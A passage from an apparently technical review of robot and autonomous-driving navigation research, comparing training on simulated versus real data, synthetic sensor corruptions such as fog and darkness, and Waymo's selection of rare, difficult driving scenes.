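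FAINT learned to steer from simulated driving, but its encoder had already been trained on real photographs. The experiment therefore can't show that a policy could do without real data altogether. However, the photographs didn't have to come from a robot, let alone from a crash or a battlefield, and a developer can get the benefit of them by downloading a public encoder.

### Older systems and a change of lighting

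Another experiment compared the simulator-trained FAINT with three earlier systems that their developers had trained on real recordings. It added a category in which the lighting changed between the mapping drive and the test, and used four routes in each category.

| System | Open space | Tight manoeuvres | Clutter | Changed lighting | All 48 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 8% | 8% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
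| PlaceNav | 67% | 25% | 33% | 0% | 31% |
| ViNT | 92% | 25% | 42% | 0% | 40% |
| FAINT, simulator-trained | 92% | 92% | 75% | 100% | 90% |

FAINT completed all 12 runs under changed lighting, and the other systems completed none. In a more controlled test on one easy route, the researchers made one map in normal indoor light (220 lux) and another in dim light (25 lux), then varied the light between those levels. ViNT completed the route when the light was close to the map's level but failed as the difference grew. FAINT succeeded at every light level with both maps.

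This does not show that simulated data is better than real data, because the older systems also differ from FAINT in their encoders and in how they compare pictures. ViNT and NoMaD also choose the next picture differently. The comparison with PlaceNav is more informative because FAINT uses PlaceNav's method of recognising places along the route. PlaceNav still failed under changed lighting, so the fault probably lay in the part that steers towards the next picture.

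Suomela and colleagues credit FAINT's success to its pretrained encoder, and the way they build training examples supports this explanation. In the real data, the goal image comes at most ten frames after the current one, or 2.5 seconds at four frames a second, so the two nearly always have the same lighting. RECON covers 18 months of changing seasons and daylight, but a policy trained this way almost never has to match a bright image with a dark one. A dataset can therefore contain difficult conditions without teaching a policy to handle them, if the training examples don't pair images from different conditions.

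Suomela and colleagues do not report testing the real-data version of FAINT, which has the same encoder, on the same routes. That test would have settled whether the success in changed light came from the encoder or from the simulated training data. If the real-data version also succeeded, the encoder would explain the result.

### From a wheeled robot to a drone

Because FAINT outputs waypoints, it can in principle steer any vehicle whose controller can follow them. Suomela and colleagues ran the simulator-trained version on a drone without further training. The drone flew at a fixed height of about 1.5 metres and no faster than 0.4 metres a second, while FAINT controlled its forward speed and turning.

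The researchers show two drone flights on two open-space routes, one of which reached its goal while the other missed it. The typical deviations from the route were 1.07 and 1.42 metres. They call these results preliminary, although they write in the abstract that the drone test "verified" generalisation. The drone flew slowly at a fixed height, so it moved much like the wheeled robot in the simulator, and its camera had the same field of view. The test didn't involve climbing, wind or a heavy payload, all of which matter for the improvised drones in Ukraine. The researchers report no drone results for the policy trained on real data, so it remains unknown whether real or simulated data transfers better to a new vehicle.

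### Ordinary routes and ordinary recordings

All the test routes were indoors, in places such as an apartment, offices and a disused fallout shelter, and none was longer than 25 metres. The real training data were public recordings not selected for failures. The experiment covers only the nominal column of the two-by-two comparison of source and content, so it can't show whether real recordings of failures are worth more than simulated failures. Jamming wouldn't have affected FAINT's choice of waypoints, because FAINT navigates only by camera.

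Suomela and colleagues have published the weights of the simulator-trained version as *FAINT-Sim*, so another laboratory could run it in smoke or with a dirty lens without repeating the training. But to test the claim about difficult data, the laboratory would also have to train new versions on real and simulated recordings of those conditions.

### Robostral Navigate

Mistral AI, a French company, used far more simulated data for Robostral Navigate, a model that follows written instructions, for example to leave the lobby and stop at a certain shelf. *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 2.4 million simulated trajectories in 350,000 scenes. The model has 8 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as FAINT. About every two seconds, it marks the point in the camera image where the robot should go next. A smaller network turns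 this point into a path, which a controller specific to the robot follows.

Having the model point to a place in the image avoids some of the problems of using different vehicles, because the answer doesn't depend on the robot's size. Majumdar and colleagues also varied the simulated robot's height from 0.4 to 1.8 metres, along with the height and angle of its camera, whereas Suomela and colleagues had matched their simulated camera to one real robot. Varying the robot should help a model that has to work on many vehicles, although Majumdar and colleagues don't test the effect separately.

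The researchers first trained the model to copy simulated experts, then used reinforcement learning on 35,000 tasks at which it often failed. The second step raised its success rate from 73.4% to 77.4% on R2R-CE, a simulated benchmark set in buildings that weren't in the training data. The best earlier system with a single camera had reached 66.9%. A run succeeds if the robot stops within three metres of its goal. A conventional path planner steers between the points the model selects, so the score doesn't test whether the smaller network can avoid obstacles.

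Robostral Navigate's four-point gain from practice is weak evidence of how much practice would help in the real world. FAINT's gain from practice was also four points in the simulator, but 57 points on the real robot. Robostral Navigate's real-world gain could be just as large or much smaller, and measuring it would require real runs with and without the practice stage.

Mistral AI's *Introducing Robostral Navigate* reports a score of 76.6% and a smaller training set than the paper's, with about 400,000 trajectories in 6,000 scenes. According to the announcement, practice added 3.2 points, which puts the score before practice at 73.4%, exactly as in the paper. Both may well describe the same model before practice, with an unexplained difference in how the company counted its data. The difference of less than a point between the final scores may therefore not show the effect of training on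 six times as many trajectories.

The real-world evidence is limited. The paper shows the system running with the same learned parameters on two quite different wheeled robots, and the announcement shows it following one long route through a working office. Neither gives a success rate or a number of runs on real robots. The company also says that the model runs on legged and flying robots, but gives no measurements for them. Robostral Navigate shows what a developer can achieve on a simulated benchmark by training on simulated driving. Because there is no version trained on real driving data for comparison, it does not show whether the model would have learned more from real driving.

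*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) provides the real-world success rates that are missing for Robostral Navigate. Researchers from NVIDIA and the robot maker Idealworks built a detailed simulation of an Idealworks test facility and used a generative model, Cosmos, to help reduce the difference between simulated and real images. In four scenarios in the real facility, training with this material raised a learned policy's success rate from 65.3% to 91.7%, still 8.3 percentage points below that of Idealworks's existing navigation software. Making the simulation resemble the place of use can evidently help a great deal. But the policy was tested in the same building that the simulation copied, so the result doesn't show how well it would work in another warehouse.

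## Darkness, blur, fog and faulty sensors: real and artificial degradation

FAINT still worked when the lighting changed, but a robot in regular use must also handle smeared lenses, failing depth sensors and rooms that are almost dark. Developers usually simulate such faults rather than wait for them to occur. They add computed noise, blur, darkness or missing data to clean recordings, a method called synthetic corruption. This takes almost no work, and the labels stay valid because a computed smear on the lens doesn't move the doorway or change which way the robot should turn.

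Several recent experiments suggest that training on synthetic corruption helps a model handle corruption of the same kind. There is much less evidence that it helps with real darkness or fog, and in one direct test on real fog it made a detector slightly worse.

### Artificial faults in NavTrust

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for indoor robots that follow written instructions or search for a particular object. Each navigation system attempts its tasks in a simulator, first with clean input and then with various faults.

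Eight of the faults affect the colour camera: motion blur, poor focus, lens flare, splashes on the lens, a black disc in the middle of the picture, low light without sensor noise, low light with sensor noise, and blackout. In blackout, each frame has a fixed chance of turning completely black. To imitate low light, the program darkens the picture unevenly, as if a single lamp lit the room. The noisy version adds the random errors that occur in a camera chip when little light reaches it.

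Four more affect the depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view: random noise, missing patches like those glass produces, false distances from light that bounces off a corner on its way back, and coarse rounding.

Jiang and colleagues also alter the instructions by rewriting them in four styles, putting important words in capitals, masking words, or adding misleading phrases. These tests have little to do with degraded sensing, but misreading instructions can also make a robot get lost.

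Faults in the robot's movement, such as a slipping wheel, appear in NavTrust only as blur in the picture. NavTrust therefore can't show how an agent would handle a vehicle that responds differently from the one it trained on, like the overloaded drones in Ukraine. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, 2021) had already tested simulated robots with drift as well as with malfunctioning cameras.

The main measure of robustness is a retention score, the average share of its clean success rate that an agent keeps:

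retention = (1/K) × Σ (success rate with fault k / success rate with clean input)

Here K is the number of faults. An agent that succeeds in 60% of clean runs, 48% of blurred ones and 30% of dark ones would score (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. The score weights every fault equally, no matter how often a robot would meet it in use.

### How seven agents coped

VLFM's robustness depends on which sensor fails. The agent, which searches for objects, kept 94% of its clean success rate on average across the image faults, more than any of the other six agents. But when Jiang and colleagues added noise to its depth images, its success rate fell from 50% to zero. VLFM builds its map from depth, so false distances ruin the map but poor colour images don't. L3MVN, which also relies heavily on depth, fell from 50% to 2%. WMNav, which makes most of its decisions from colour images, only dropped from 55% to 49%.

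Agents without a depth camera had the opposite weakness. Blackout reduced the success rates of NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL by 22 to 27%. ETPNav and L3MVN both use depth, and their success rates fell by 15% and 0% respectively. A second sensor apparently helps most when the agent doesn't rely on it entirely.

ETPNav did well with faulty images but badly with unfamiliar wording. When the researchers rewrote its instructions in a professional or formal style, its success rate fell by 37 to 40%, while NaVid's fell by 22 to 26%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ETPNav's small language component had learned from too narrow a range of instructions.

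### Three ways to train ETPNav on faults

The researchers then tried to make ETPNav more robust to faulty images. Data augmentation adds artificial faults to the training images, either a new fault for each frame or the same one for a whole episode, as a smear on a real lens would persist. Distillation trains a second model to make the same decisions from degraded input as a model already trained on such faults. Adapters are small extra layers trained to correct the features extracted from a faulty image, while the original network's weights stay fixed.

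ETPNav originally succeeded in 65% of clean runs on these tasks. Its retention score for depth faults was 0.62 before training with adapters.

| Training | Retention, image faults | Retention, depth faults | Success with noisy depth | Success with missing depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fault in each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 | 33% | 51% |
| Same fault for a whole episode | 0.92 | 0.72 | 59% | 25% |
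| Same, with stronger faults | 0.94 | 0.75 | 42% | 29% |
| More practice on the hardest faults | 0.93 | 0.73 | 38% | 32% |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 42% | 66% |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 | 55% | 54% |

All of these versions trained on computed faults, so the large differences in their results with depth input must come from the training method. Simply adding faults to the training data raised retention from 0.62 to between 0.67 and 0.75, while distillation reached 0.85 and adapters 0.89. The adapters failed on colour images, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a poor fit with the network that processes those images.

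Keeping one fault for a whole episode gave a better average for depth than changing it every frame, but its success rate with missing depth was only half as high. It would therefore be the worse choice for a robot in a building full of glass, which can cause missing depth readings. Some of the variation may be due to chance, since the researchers tested the remedies on only a subset of the tasks.

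The table omits each retrained version's success rate on clean input. Its retention scores match what one gets by dividing by 65%, the original agent's clean success rate, so they would not show whether a retrained version had become worse in ordinary conditions. As in Alaba and Motai's experiment, training and testing also used the same kinds of fault, so the scores don't show how an agent would cope with an unfamiliar one.

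Jiang and colleagues handled unfamiliar wording in the instructions by having a language model rewrite it in the style the agents had trained on, leaving the agents themselves unchanged. With a language model fine-tuned for this task, retention rose by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. Making the input more like the training data can therefore be an alternative to training on difficult data, at least where the lost information can be recovered, which is impossible when a camera frame is completely black.

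### The test on a real robot

Jiang and colleagues also ran ETPNav and Uni-NaVid on a wheeled robot in a laboratory and counted the steps to the goal, where a step is one move forward or one turn. With clean input, both needed 25. Uni-NaVid, which has no depth camera, failed in noisy low light and under blackout. ETPNav reached the goal both times but took much longer, and data augmentation recovered some of the loss:

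| Condition | ETPNav, original | ETPNav, trained on faults |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy low light | 50 steps | 42 steps |
| Blackout | 52 steps | 46 steps |

The faults had added 25 and 27 steps, and the training removed only eight and six of them, respectively. The agent would probably have done even worse in a longer or more cluttered space.

It is hard to judge how much these figures show. The paper gives one step count for each condition, but neither it nor the *NavTrust* project page gives the number of runs behind each count. If each count comes from a single run, a few extra turns at one corner could account for the whole improvement. There is also no count for the retrained agent with clean input. If it needed only 18 steps with clean input instead of 25, the gain would have little to do with darkness.

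Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they dimmed the lights or altered the camera's pictures with software. Software seems more likely, at least for blackout, because the conditions have the same names as the computed faults in the simulator and blacking out random frames by hand would be difficult. In that case, the training still helped in a test with real rooms, motors and cameras, which is encouraging, but the darkness would have been as artificial as in the simulator.

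### Noise in a map

*NavOne* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of degraded training data more clearly. The NavOne system reads an instruction and an overhead map of a building and predicts the whole route at once. The map's three layers record colours, free and blocked cells, and object types. A program degrades the map by giving some cells random object labels, swapping free cells with blocked ones, and adding noise to the colours.

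The researchers trained the same model once on clean maps and once on maps with 10% noise, then tested both on 1,003 routes in unfamiliar simulated buildings:

| Noise in the test map | Success, trained on clean maps | Success, trained with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| 5% | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 36.8% | 44.2% |
| 30% | 29.7% | 42.0% |

At 30% noise, the second version completed about 123 more routes. Only the training maps differed, so the improvement came from the noise in them, and it held even with three times as much noise as the model had trained on. Training with noise also didn't reduce performance on clean maps, where the second version completed about 12 more routes, a difference small enough to be chance. NavOne's other improvements came from its design, where changes to the network's attention mechanism had raised success on clean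 maps from 40% to 47% before the researchers added any noise.

The computed noise affects scattered cells, whereas errors in real maps tend to come in blocks. A robot that misjudges its own position may draw a whole wall in the wrong place, and a recognition model that mistakes a sofa for a bed mislabels the entire sofa. A network can correct a scattered error from the neighbouring cells, but when a whole wall is misplaced, those cells are wrong too. Zhan and colleagues also ran NavOne on maps that another program built from video of a real corridor. They show two successful routes but give no success rate or comparison between the two kinds of training for this test.

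### Blur and low light in driving plans

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) combined degraded images with a new training method for self-driving cars. The method adds a library of learned driving situations, each paired with a path that a human driver took, to an existing driving model, SparseDrive. A Gaussian process, a statistical technique, compares the current scene with this library, predicts a path from the closest matches and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Training then adjusts SparseDrive to match both these predictions and the human drivers' paths. The idea is that a slightly blurred image of a left turn should still resemble other left turns, so the car's plan shouldn't change much.

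The researchers computed low light and motion blur for recordings from Boston and Singapore. They report how the method and the degraded training images performed separately and together. In the table, the first figure is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and the second is the collision rate:

| Version | Low light | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| Original SparseDrive | 0.577 m, 0.145% | 0.729 m, 0.369% |
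| Degraded images only | 0.547 m, 0.228% | 0.573 m, 0.118% |
| New method only | 0.564 m, 0.129% | 0.671 m, 0.208% |
| Both | 0.526 m, 0.090% | 0.541 m, 0.104% |

Under blur, the degraded images alone reduced the path error by 0.156 metres, compared with 0.058 metres for the method. Using both was only slightly better than using the images alone.

The low-light results are harder to interpret. Degraded images alone brought the path closer to the human driver's but raised the collision rate, while the combination improved both measures. The test set had about 6,000 samples, so rates of 0.145% and 0.228% correspond to only about nine and 14 collisions, and a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

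The computed darkness was also probably not much of a challenge. Yasarla and colleagues write that SparseDrive's performance dropped significantly in both conditions, but its path error in low light was lower than the 0.65 metres they report for the original images, and its collision rate was almost the same. SparseDrive also receives data on the car's own motion, so it can probably predict much of the car's path over the next three seconds without a good view of the road.

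The test compares the planned paths with a recording, and no car drove any of them, so errors can't compound as they do when a policy steers the car.

### Does computed robustness carry over to nature?

In image classification, Taori and colleagues (2020) found that models more robust to synthetic corruption were often little or no more robust to natural shifts, which are differences between sets of real, unaltered photographs. If the same is true in navigation, training on synthetic faults could raise a vehicle's test scores without improving how it navigates in bad weather.

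The gains of NavOne and RoCA don't answer this objection, because a program produced the faults in both training and testing. NavTrust's robot tests would partly answer it if the researchers had actually dimmed the lights.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested the link directly for models that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. They took many models trained on ordinary street pictures and compared their scores on computed corruptions with their scores on real pictures of fog, rain, snow and night. The correlation was 0.76 overall, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. For individual conditions it varied enormously:

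| Computed corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a synthetic corruption evidently need not affect a model in the same way as the real condition it is named after. The weak result for night, however, came from a simple change of brightness and may not apply to NavTrust's low light, which includes sensor noise.

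The overall correlation of 0.76 is only a partial answer to Taori and colleagues. A model that is better at recognising street scenes in general should score higher on both tests, even if it loses as much as the others in bad weather. Even if developers can use computer-generated snow to choose between finished models, they still don't know whether training on it would improve any of them.

### Training on computed fog and testing in real fog

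Fog is a good case for that question because its basic optics are simple. Programs that add fog to a photograph commonly calculate each pixel as

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where J is the pixel's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. If β is 0.02 per metre, an object 50 metres away keeps about 37% of its own colour and one 150 metres away keeps only 5%.

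Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, applied this formula to 270,000 daytime pictures from the Waymo driving data set. They trained one detector to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the clear pictures, another on pictures with fog of a single density, and a third on a mixture of five densities. Both detectors trained on fog did better in computed fog than the one trained on clear pictures. They also tested all three on 1,140 pictures of real fog, using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed objects and false detections.

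The clear-trained detector scored 0.065, slightly higher than the versions trained on one density of computed fog (0.063) and on five (0.059). Training on computed fog therefore made detection in real fog slightly worse, as one would expect from Taori and colleagues' objection. An older set of computed fog images, which other researchers had made from the KITTI recordings, did not help either.

But the scores are so low that fog can hardly be the only problem. The clear-trained detector averaged about 0.335 on clear Waymo pictures, and the real fog pictures came from a different data set and region. If the detectors failed mainly because the camera and streets were unfamiliar, even perfect simulated fog could not have helped much.

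Training on real fog was far more effective. A detector trained on roughly 800 of the real fog pictures scored 0.255 on others from the same data set, beating the one trained on 270,000 synthetic pictures. But the real training pictures also matched the test pictures in camera and region, so the fog itself may account for only part of the improvement. To find out how much it contributed, the researchers could have trained another detector on 800 clear pictures from the same data set.

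Combining the two sources helped a little. Detectors trained on computed fog and then real fog scored between 0.259 and 0.279, although results varied between training runs. The comparison didn't include detectors trained first on the same pictures without fog, so the extra traffic scenes may have helped more than the fog in them.

In a separate study, people judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than the older KITTI fog in 93% of comparisons, but training on the older fog produced a detection score at least as high. A developer therefore can't tell by looking whether simulated weather will make good training data.

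### When the clear pictures come from the right place

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained an image generator mostly on pairs of simulated street scenes, one clear and one in bad weather, then used it to turn real clear pictures into bad-weather ones. A model that labels the pixels of street scenes scored 78.57% on real pictures of bad conditions without any real bad-weather training data, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. An established competitor, SoMA, scored 78.8%.

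This result partly answers Taori and colleagues, because the test used natural weather. The near tie with SoMA doesn't prove that generated weather is as good as real weather, since the two systems also differ in other ways. The most likely reason generated weather did so much better here than in Mohamed and Huang's experiment is that the clear pictures came from ACDC, the same data set as the test. Its clear and bad-weather pictures show the same places, so the generator only had to add the weather.

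ACDC could also provide the missing comparison for the off-nominal column of the two-by-two design. A researcher could train one model on ACDC's real fog pictures and another on the matching clear pictures with computed fog added, then test both in real fog on other streets. The obstacle is the small number of real fog pictures. *FogDrive* (2026) counts about 1,000 in ACDC and 101 in an older collection called Foggy Driving.

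Developers keep returning to computed fog because of this scarcity, and because it lets them choose the density. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) describes separate detectors for five levels of computed fog. In the densest fog, specialised training raised the share of objects found from 7.6% to 23.2%, but the detector still missed more than three quarters of them. A car with several specialised detectors would also have to work out how thick the fog was before choosing which one to use.

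### Fog for laser scanners, and rain from sprinklers

Mohamed and Huang's real fog pictures came from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic and colleagues, 2020), which trained on clear-weather data. The project's vehicle carried a laser scanner, radar and infrared cameras as well as an ordinary camera, so it had other sources of information when fog hid the road. Hahner and colleagues (2021) instead trained on laser-scanner recordings with simulated fog and tested on real fog. The two projects don't show which training approach is better, because they also used different sensors.

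Laser scanners, which send out a pulse of light and time its echo, need their own simulation. In fog, the echo from a distant car gets weaker, and the droplets in between send back echoes too. Hahner and colleagues' method calculates both, and Mohamed and Huang's program keeps the stronger one. A car can therefore vanish from the simulated recording, and a phantom point can appear in the empty air in front of it. A program that only deleted distant points would leave out these phantoms, and a navigation model trained on its output might brake when real fog produces them.

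Engineers can also produce bad weather physically, which avoids computing what the sensor would register, but the result may still be unrealistic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes two checks for artificial rain at a closed test site. One compares the raindrops with those in natural rain. The other compares a laser scanner's readings of a dummy in the artificial rain with its readings of a dummy 20 metres away in natural rain. The second check matters more for training because a model learns from the readings. A developer could test computed fog similarly by scanning a dummy in clear air and in real fog, adding computed fog to the clear scan, and checking whether the two foggy scans agree.

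## Rare driving scenes: selected from logs or generated in simulation

Many dangerous events on the road, such as a cyclist losing control, a sofa lying in the lane or a driver coming the wrong way up a slip road, have little to do with weather or faulty sensors. A company with a fleet of self-driving cars can search its recordings for such scenes or generate them in a simulator. Researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo found that training on selected difficult scenes reduced simulated collisions, but some of the resulting models also covered less distance. A team at Apple trained a system without any recordings of human driving, and it beat the best earlier systems on three simulated benchmarks.

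### How Waymo scored difficulty

Most driving data shows ordinary scenes. *CorrectAD* (2025) cites a count in which the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of Waymo's recordings in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. In about half of the sample, nothing was moving except the Waymo car. In another quarter, the other road users may have been too far away to affect it.

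To find the difficult scenes automatically, Bronstein and colleagues used results from Waymo's routine testing. Engineers replay recorded scenes in a simulator with new planning software driving the car, and people review runs that may have gone wrong. The researchers counted a scene as difficult if the software caused a collision or a near miss.

One network converted each 10-second scene into a list of numbers, using one overhead picture of the car's path and another of the road and other traffic. A second, smaller network was trained on 5,600 difficult scenes and 80,000 others to predict from these numbers whether planning software would have difficulty. It gave each new scene a score between 0 and 1. The scores can be used to rank scenes but aren't probabilities, because the researchers left the great majority of uneventful scenes out of the training set.

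The labels came from several versions of the planning software in different areas, so the score should reflect the scene more than the quirks of any one version. Scoring a scene also takes far less computation than simulating it.

### Fewer collisions from a tenth of the data

Bronstein and colleagues then used the scores to choose training scenes for a new driving model, which learns by imitation. It drives in a simulator while a second network tries to tell its driving from the recorded driving, and it improves by making the two harder to tell apart. The full training set had over 5 million scenes, or 14,000 hours, but most versions of the model used only a tenth of that amount. The researchers tested each version on 20,000 randomly chosen scenes from a different period:

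| Training scenes | Share from the hardest tenth | Collision | Left the route | Left the road | Any of these | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1.46% | 1.38% | 0.73% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 10% | 1.50% | 1.34% | 0.67% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 0% | 4.15% | 1.14% | 0.98% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Gradual shift to hard scenes | 10%, rising to 35% | 1.25% | 1.19% | 0.74% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
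| Weighted towards hard scenes | 57% | 1.17% | 1.35% | 0.75% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Hardest tenth | 100% | 1.23% | 1.33% | 0.74% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Hardest hundredth | 100% | 1.39% | 1.53% | 0.99% | 3.66% | 79.4% |

The last column compares the distance the model drove along the route with the distance the recorded car drove. The 35% and 57% in the second column are calculated here from the paper's sampling weights.

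Training on all the data gave no measurable improvement over training on a random tenth. Choosing a tenth with more difficult scenes did help. The gradual version, also trained on a tenth, had about 50 fewer collisions per 20,000 scenes than the version trained on a random tenth.

Bronstein and colleagues report 15% fewer collisions and 14% better route adherence than with training on the full data set. The 14% is a relative reduction in the share of scenes in which the model left its route, which fell from 1.38% to 1.19%, so the share in which it stayed on the route rose only from 98.6% to 98.8%. The saving in data also applies only to training, because Waymo still had to record the full 14,000 hours to have enough difficult scenes to choose from.

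None of these models was close to ready for the road. A collision in 1.25% of 10-second scenes is about one every 13 minutes, although some collisions happened because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and didn't react. Selection might help a much better driving system less, or it might help more because that system's remaining errors would be concentrated in difficult scenes.

### Adding rewards to imitation

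Imitation works less well in rare scenes because there are few recordings to copy, and the human driver may not have handled them well. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) therefore combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The model was trained to copy recorded driving and was penalised for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The study used over 100,000 miles of Waymo's driving in San Francisco and the same kind of difficulty score as Bronstein and colleagues.

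The table shows how often the car collided or left the road. The imitation method is the one that Bronstein and colleagues used.

| Method | Training scenes | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, general test set | Distance covered, general test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All | 7.28% | 2.48% | 99.6% |
| Imitation | Hardest tenth | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Imitation | Hardest hundredth | 4.24% | 3.79% | 93.1% |
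| Imitation and rewards | All | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Imitation and rewards | Hardest tenth | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
| Imitation and rewards | Hardest hundredth | 3.61% | 3.38% | 75.0% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise a 38% reduction in failures on the hardest scenes, from 4.21% to 2.59%. On the general test set, however, the combined method failed more often than imitation alone when trained on all scenes or on the hardest tenth, and slightly less often when trained on the hardest hundredth. The difference is largest for training on all scenes. The other two differences are small and could be due to chance, since each figure averages only three training runs.

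Part of that disadvantage may come from the simulator. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method in difficult scenes. In 15 of the combined method's failures, another car hit the simulated car because it was no longer where the recorded car had been. The same thing happened in six of the failures of imitation alone. The other cars replay recorded movements, so they can hit a car that slows down in front of them when a real driver would have braked.

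With both methods, the car covered less ground as Lu and colleagues narrowed the training set to harder scenes. The figures for the hardest 1% of scenes are very uncertain (the combined method's 75% varied by about 17 points between training runs), but the fall from 95.3% to 87.6% is much clearer. In another experiment, they added a small reward for progress and recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe. Too large a reward made performance worse.

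### Why a larger share of hard scenes can hurt

In a training set of fixed size, more hard scenes mean fewer ordinary ones. Bronstein and colleagues saw the effect in their easier test scenes, where the versions trained on the hardest tenth or weighted strongly towards hard scenes did no better than the version trained on a random tenth. Sometimes they did worse, particularly at staying on the route and the road. When the easiest tenth was added back to the hardest, the overall failure rate fell from 3.10% to 2.94%, though this also doubled the training data.

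The best share of rare scenes depends on the task and the training method. Gao and colleagues' driving model did best when about 20% of its data came from takeovers and the seconds before them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a training mix in which 50 generated scenes, each repeated eight times, make up about 13.6% of the samples. Repeating scenes raises their share without adding variety.

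Bronstein and colleagues also tried a method that increased a group's share of the training samples when the model was doing badly on that group. In its strong form, the method soon took at least three quarters of the samples from the hardest tenth of scenes. Without further adjustment, it produced a collision rate of 1.06%. When the researchers scaled each scene's influence back to its natural proportion, the rate rose to 1.99%, worse than training on a random tenth. The samples were still mostly hard scenes, so those scenes apparently had to count for more in training as well as appear more often. The scaling probably also did some harm by giving a few easy scenes a great deal of influence and making training noisier.

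The 1.06% version covered 81.2% of the recorded distance, the same as the random tenth, so a large share of hard scenes doesn't always make a car slower. But this version was the best of 15 settings of the adaptive methods, so its collision rate is probably partly due to luck.

Errors in choosing and labelling scenes may also cause harm. Suppose one scene in a thousand is truly difficult, and a program flags 90% of these but also 1% of the others. Only about 8% of the flagged scenes would be truly difficult. The program would still be very useful, but a developer who trained only on its selection would be training mostly on scenes flagged by mistake. Even in a truly difficult scene, the recorded action may be a poor one to copy, like the late corrections in the takeovers that Ren and colleagues adjusted. Neither Waymo study measures how much such errors affect the result.

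A model can also become too cautious. Drivers often brake or give way in difficult scenes, so a model trained mostly on such scenes may learn to do so even when the road is clear. The clearest sign of this is a further test by Bronstein and colleagues, in busy scenes where some of the other vehicles were controlled by a learned model and could react. The model trained on 57% hard scenes had a collision rate of 1.16%, against 1.47% for the one trained on a random tenth of the data. But it covered only 75.5% of the recorded distance instead of 84.6%, and the researchers didn't know why.

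A car that drives a shorter distance has fewer chances to hit something. Dividing the collision rates by the distances, a rough correction, reduces the improvement from 21% to about 12%. Passengers might accept a slower ride for that improvement, but the break-even calculation from the opening section would also have to include the lost time and any collisions that hesitant driving causes.

### Data selection since 2025

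Later researchers have moved away from looking for difficult scenes alone. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide the available recordings into groups, for example by city, and estimate how quickly each group stops being useful. Short training runs supply the figures for the formula

gain = a × (1 − exp(−n/τ))

where n is the number of clips added from a group, a is the most that the group could ever add to the driving score, and τ determines how quickly the gain levels off. The program then adds one clip at a time from whichever group promises the largest next gain.

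Suppose, for illustration, that clips of busy junctions could add up to 2 points with τ = 500, and motorway clips up to 5 points with τ = 5,000. The first junction clip adds about 0.004 points and the first motorway clip 0.001, so the program starts with junctions. After about 690 junction clips, the next one adds only as much as a motorway clip, so the program begins to take both.

Dimlioglu and colleagues report that their selection method led to better driving scores than several others, with up to 80% less data. It also matched the result of training on the full set with 42% fewer samples. One of the other methods chose the clips about which the model was most uncertain, a common stand-in for difficulty. The driving score combines nine measures, including collisions, staying in lane, obeying traffic lights, progress and comfort, so a model can't do well just by being cautious.

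The formula treats each group's effect as independent of the others, and as long as a is positive, it never predicts that adding clips will make the model worse. It therefore can't represent the kind of harm that Bronstein and colleagues found when hard scenes crowded out easy ones. The experiments were also small, adding at most 8,000 clips of 10 seconds, or about 22 hours of driving. At that size, a model may still have a lot to learn from ordinary scenes.

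Within each group, Dimlioglu and colleagues rank clips by the current model's driving score and take the highest-scoring first. If the formula is printed correctly, they favor clips on which the model already drives well, the opposite of what Waymo's researchers did.

Other teams still select hard scenes, but often after the model has learned to drive. *FactorDrive* (2026) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that uses only scenes on which the partly trained model did badly. These made up 4.8% of the training samples in one collection (4,910 of 103,288) and 31.3% in another (6,407 of 20,438), partly because the researchers defined a bad result differently for each collection.

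*AXE* (2026), a report on a driving competition entry, describes a similar procedure. The team first added clips of rare manoeuvres such as lane changes, trained the model, and then looked for clips that resembled its failures. They chose 1,400 clips in all and corrected their map labels before training on them. Selecting a small number of scenes makes such checking practical.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

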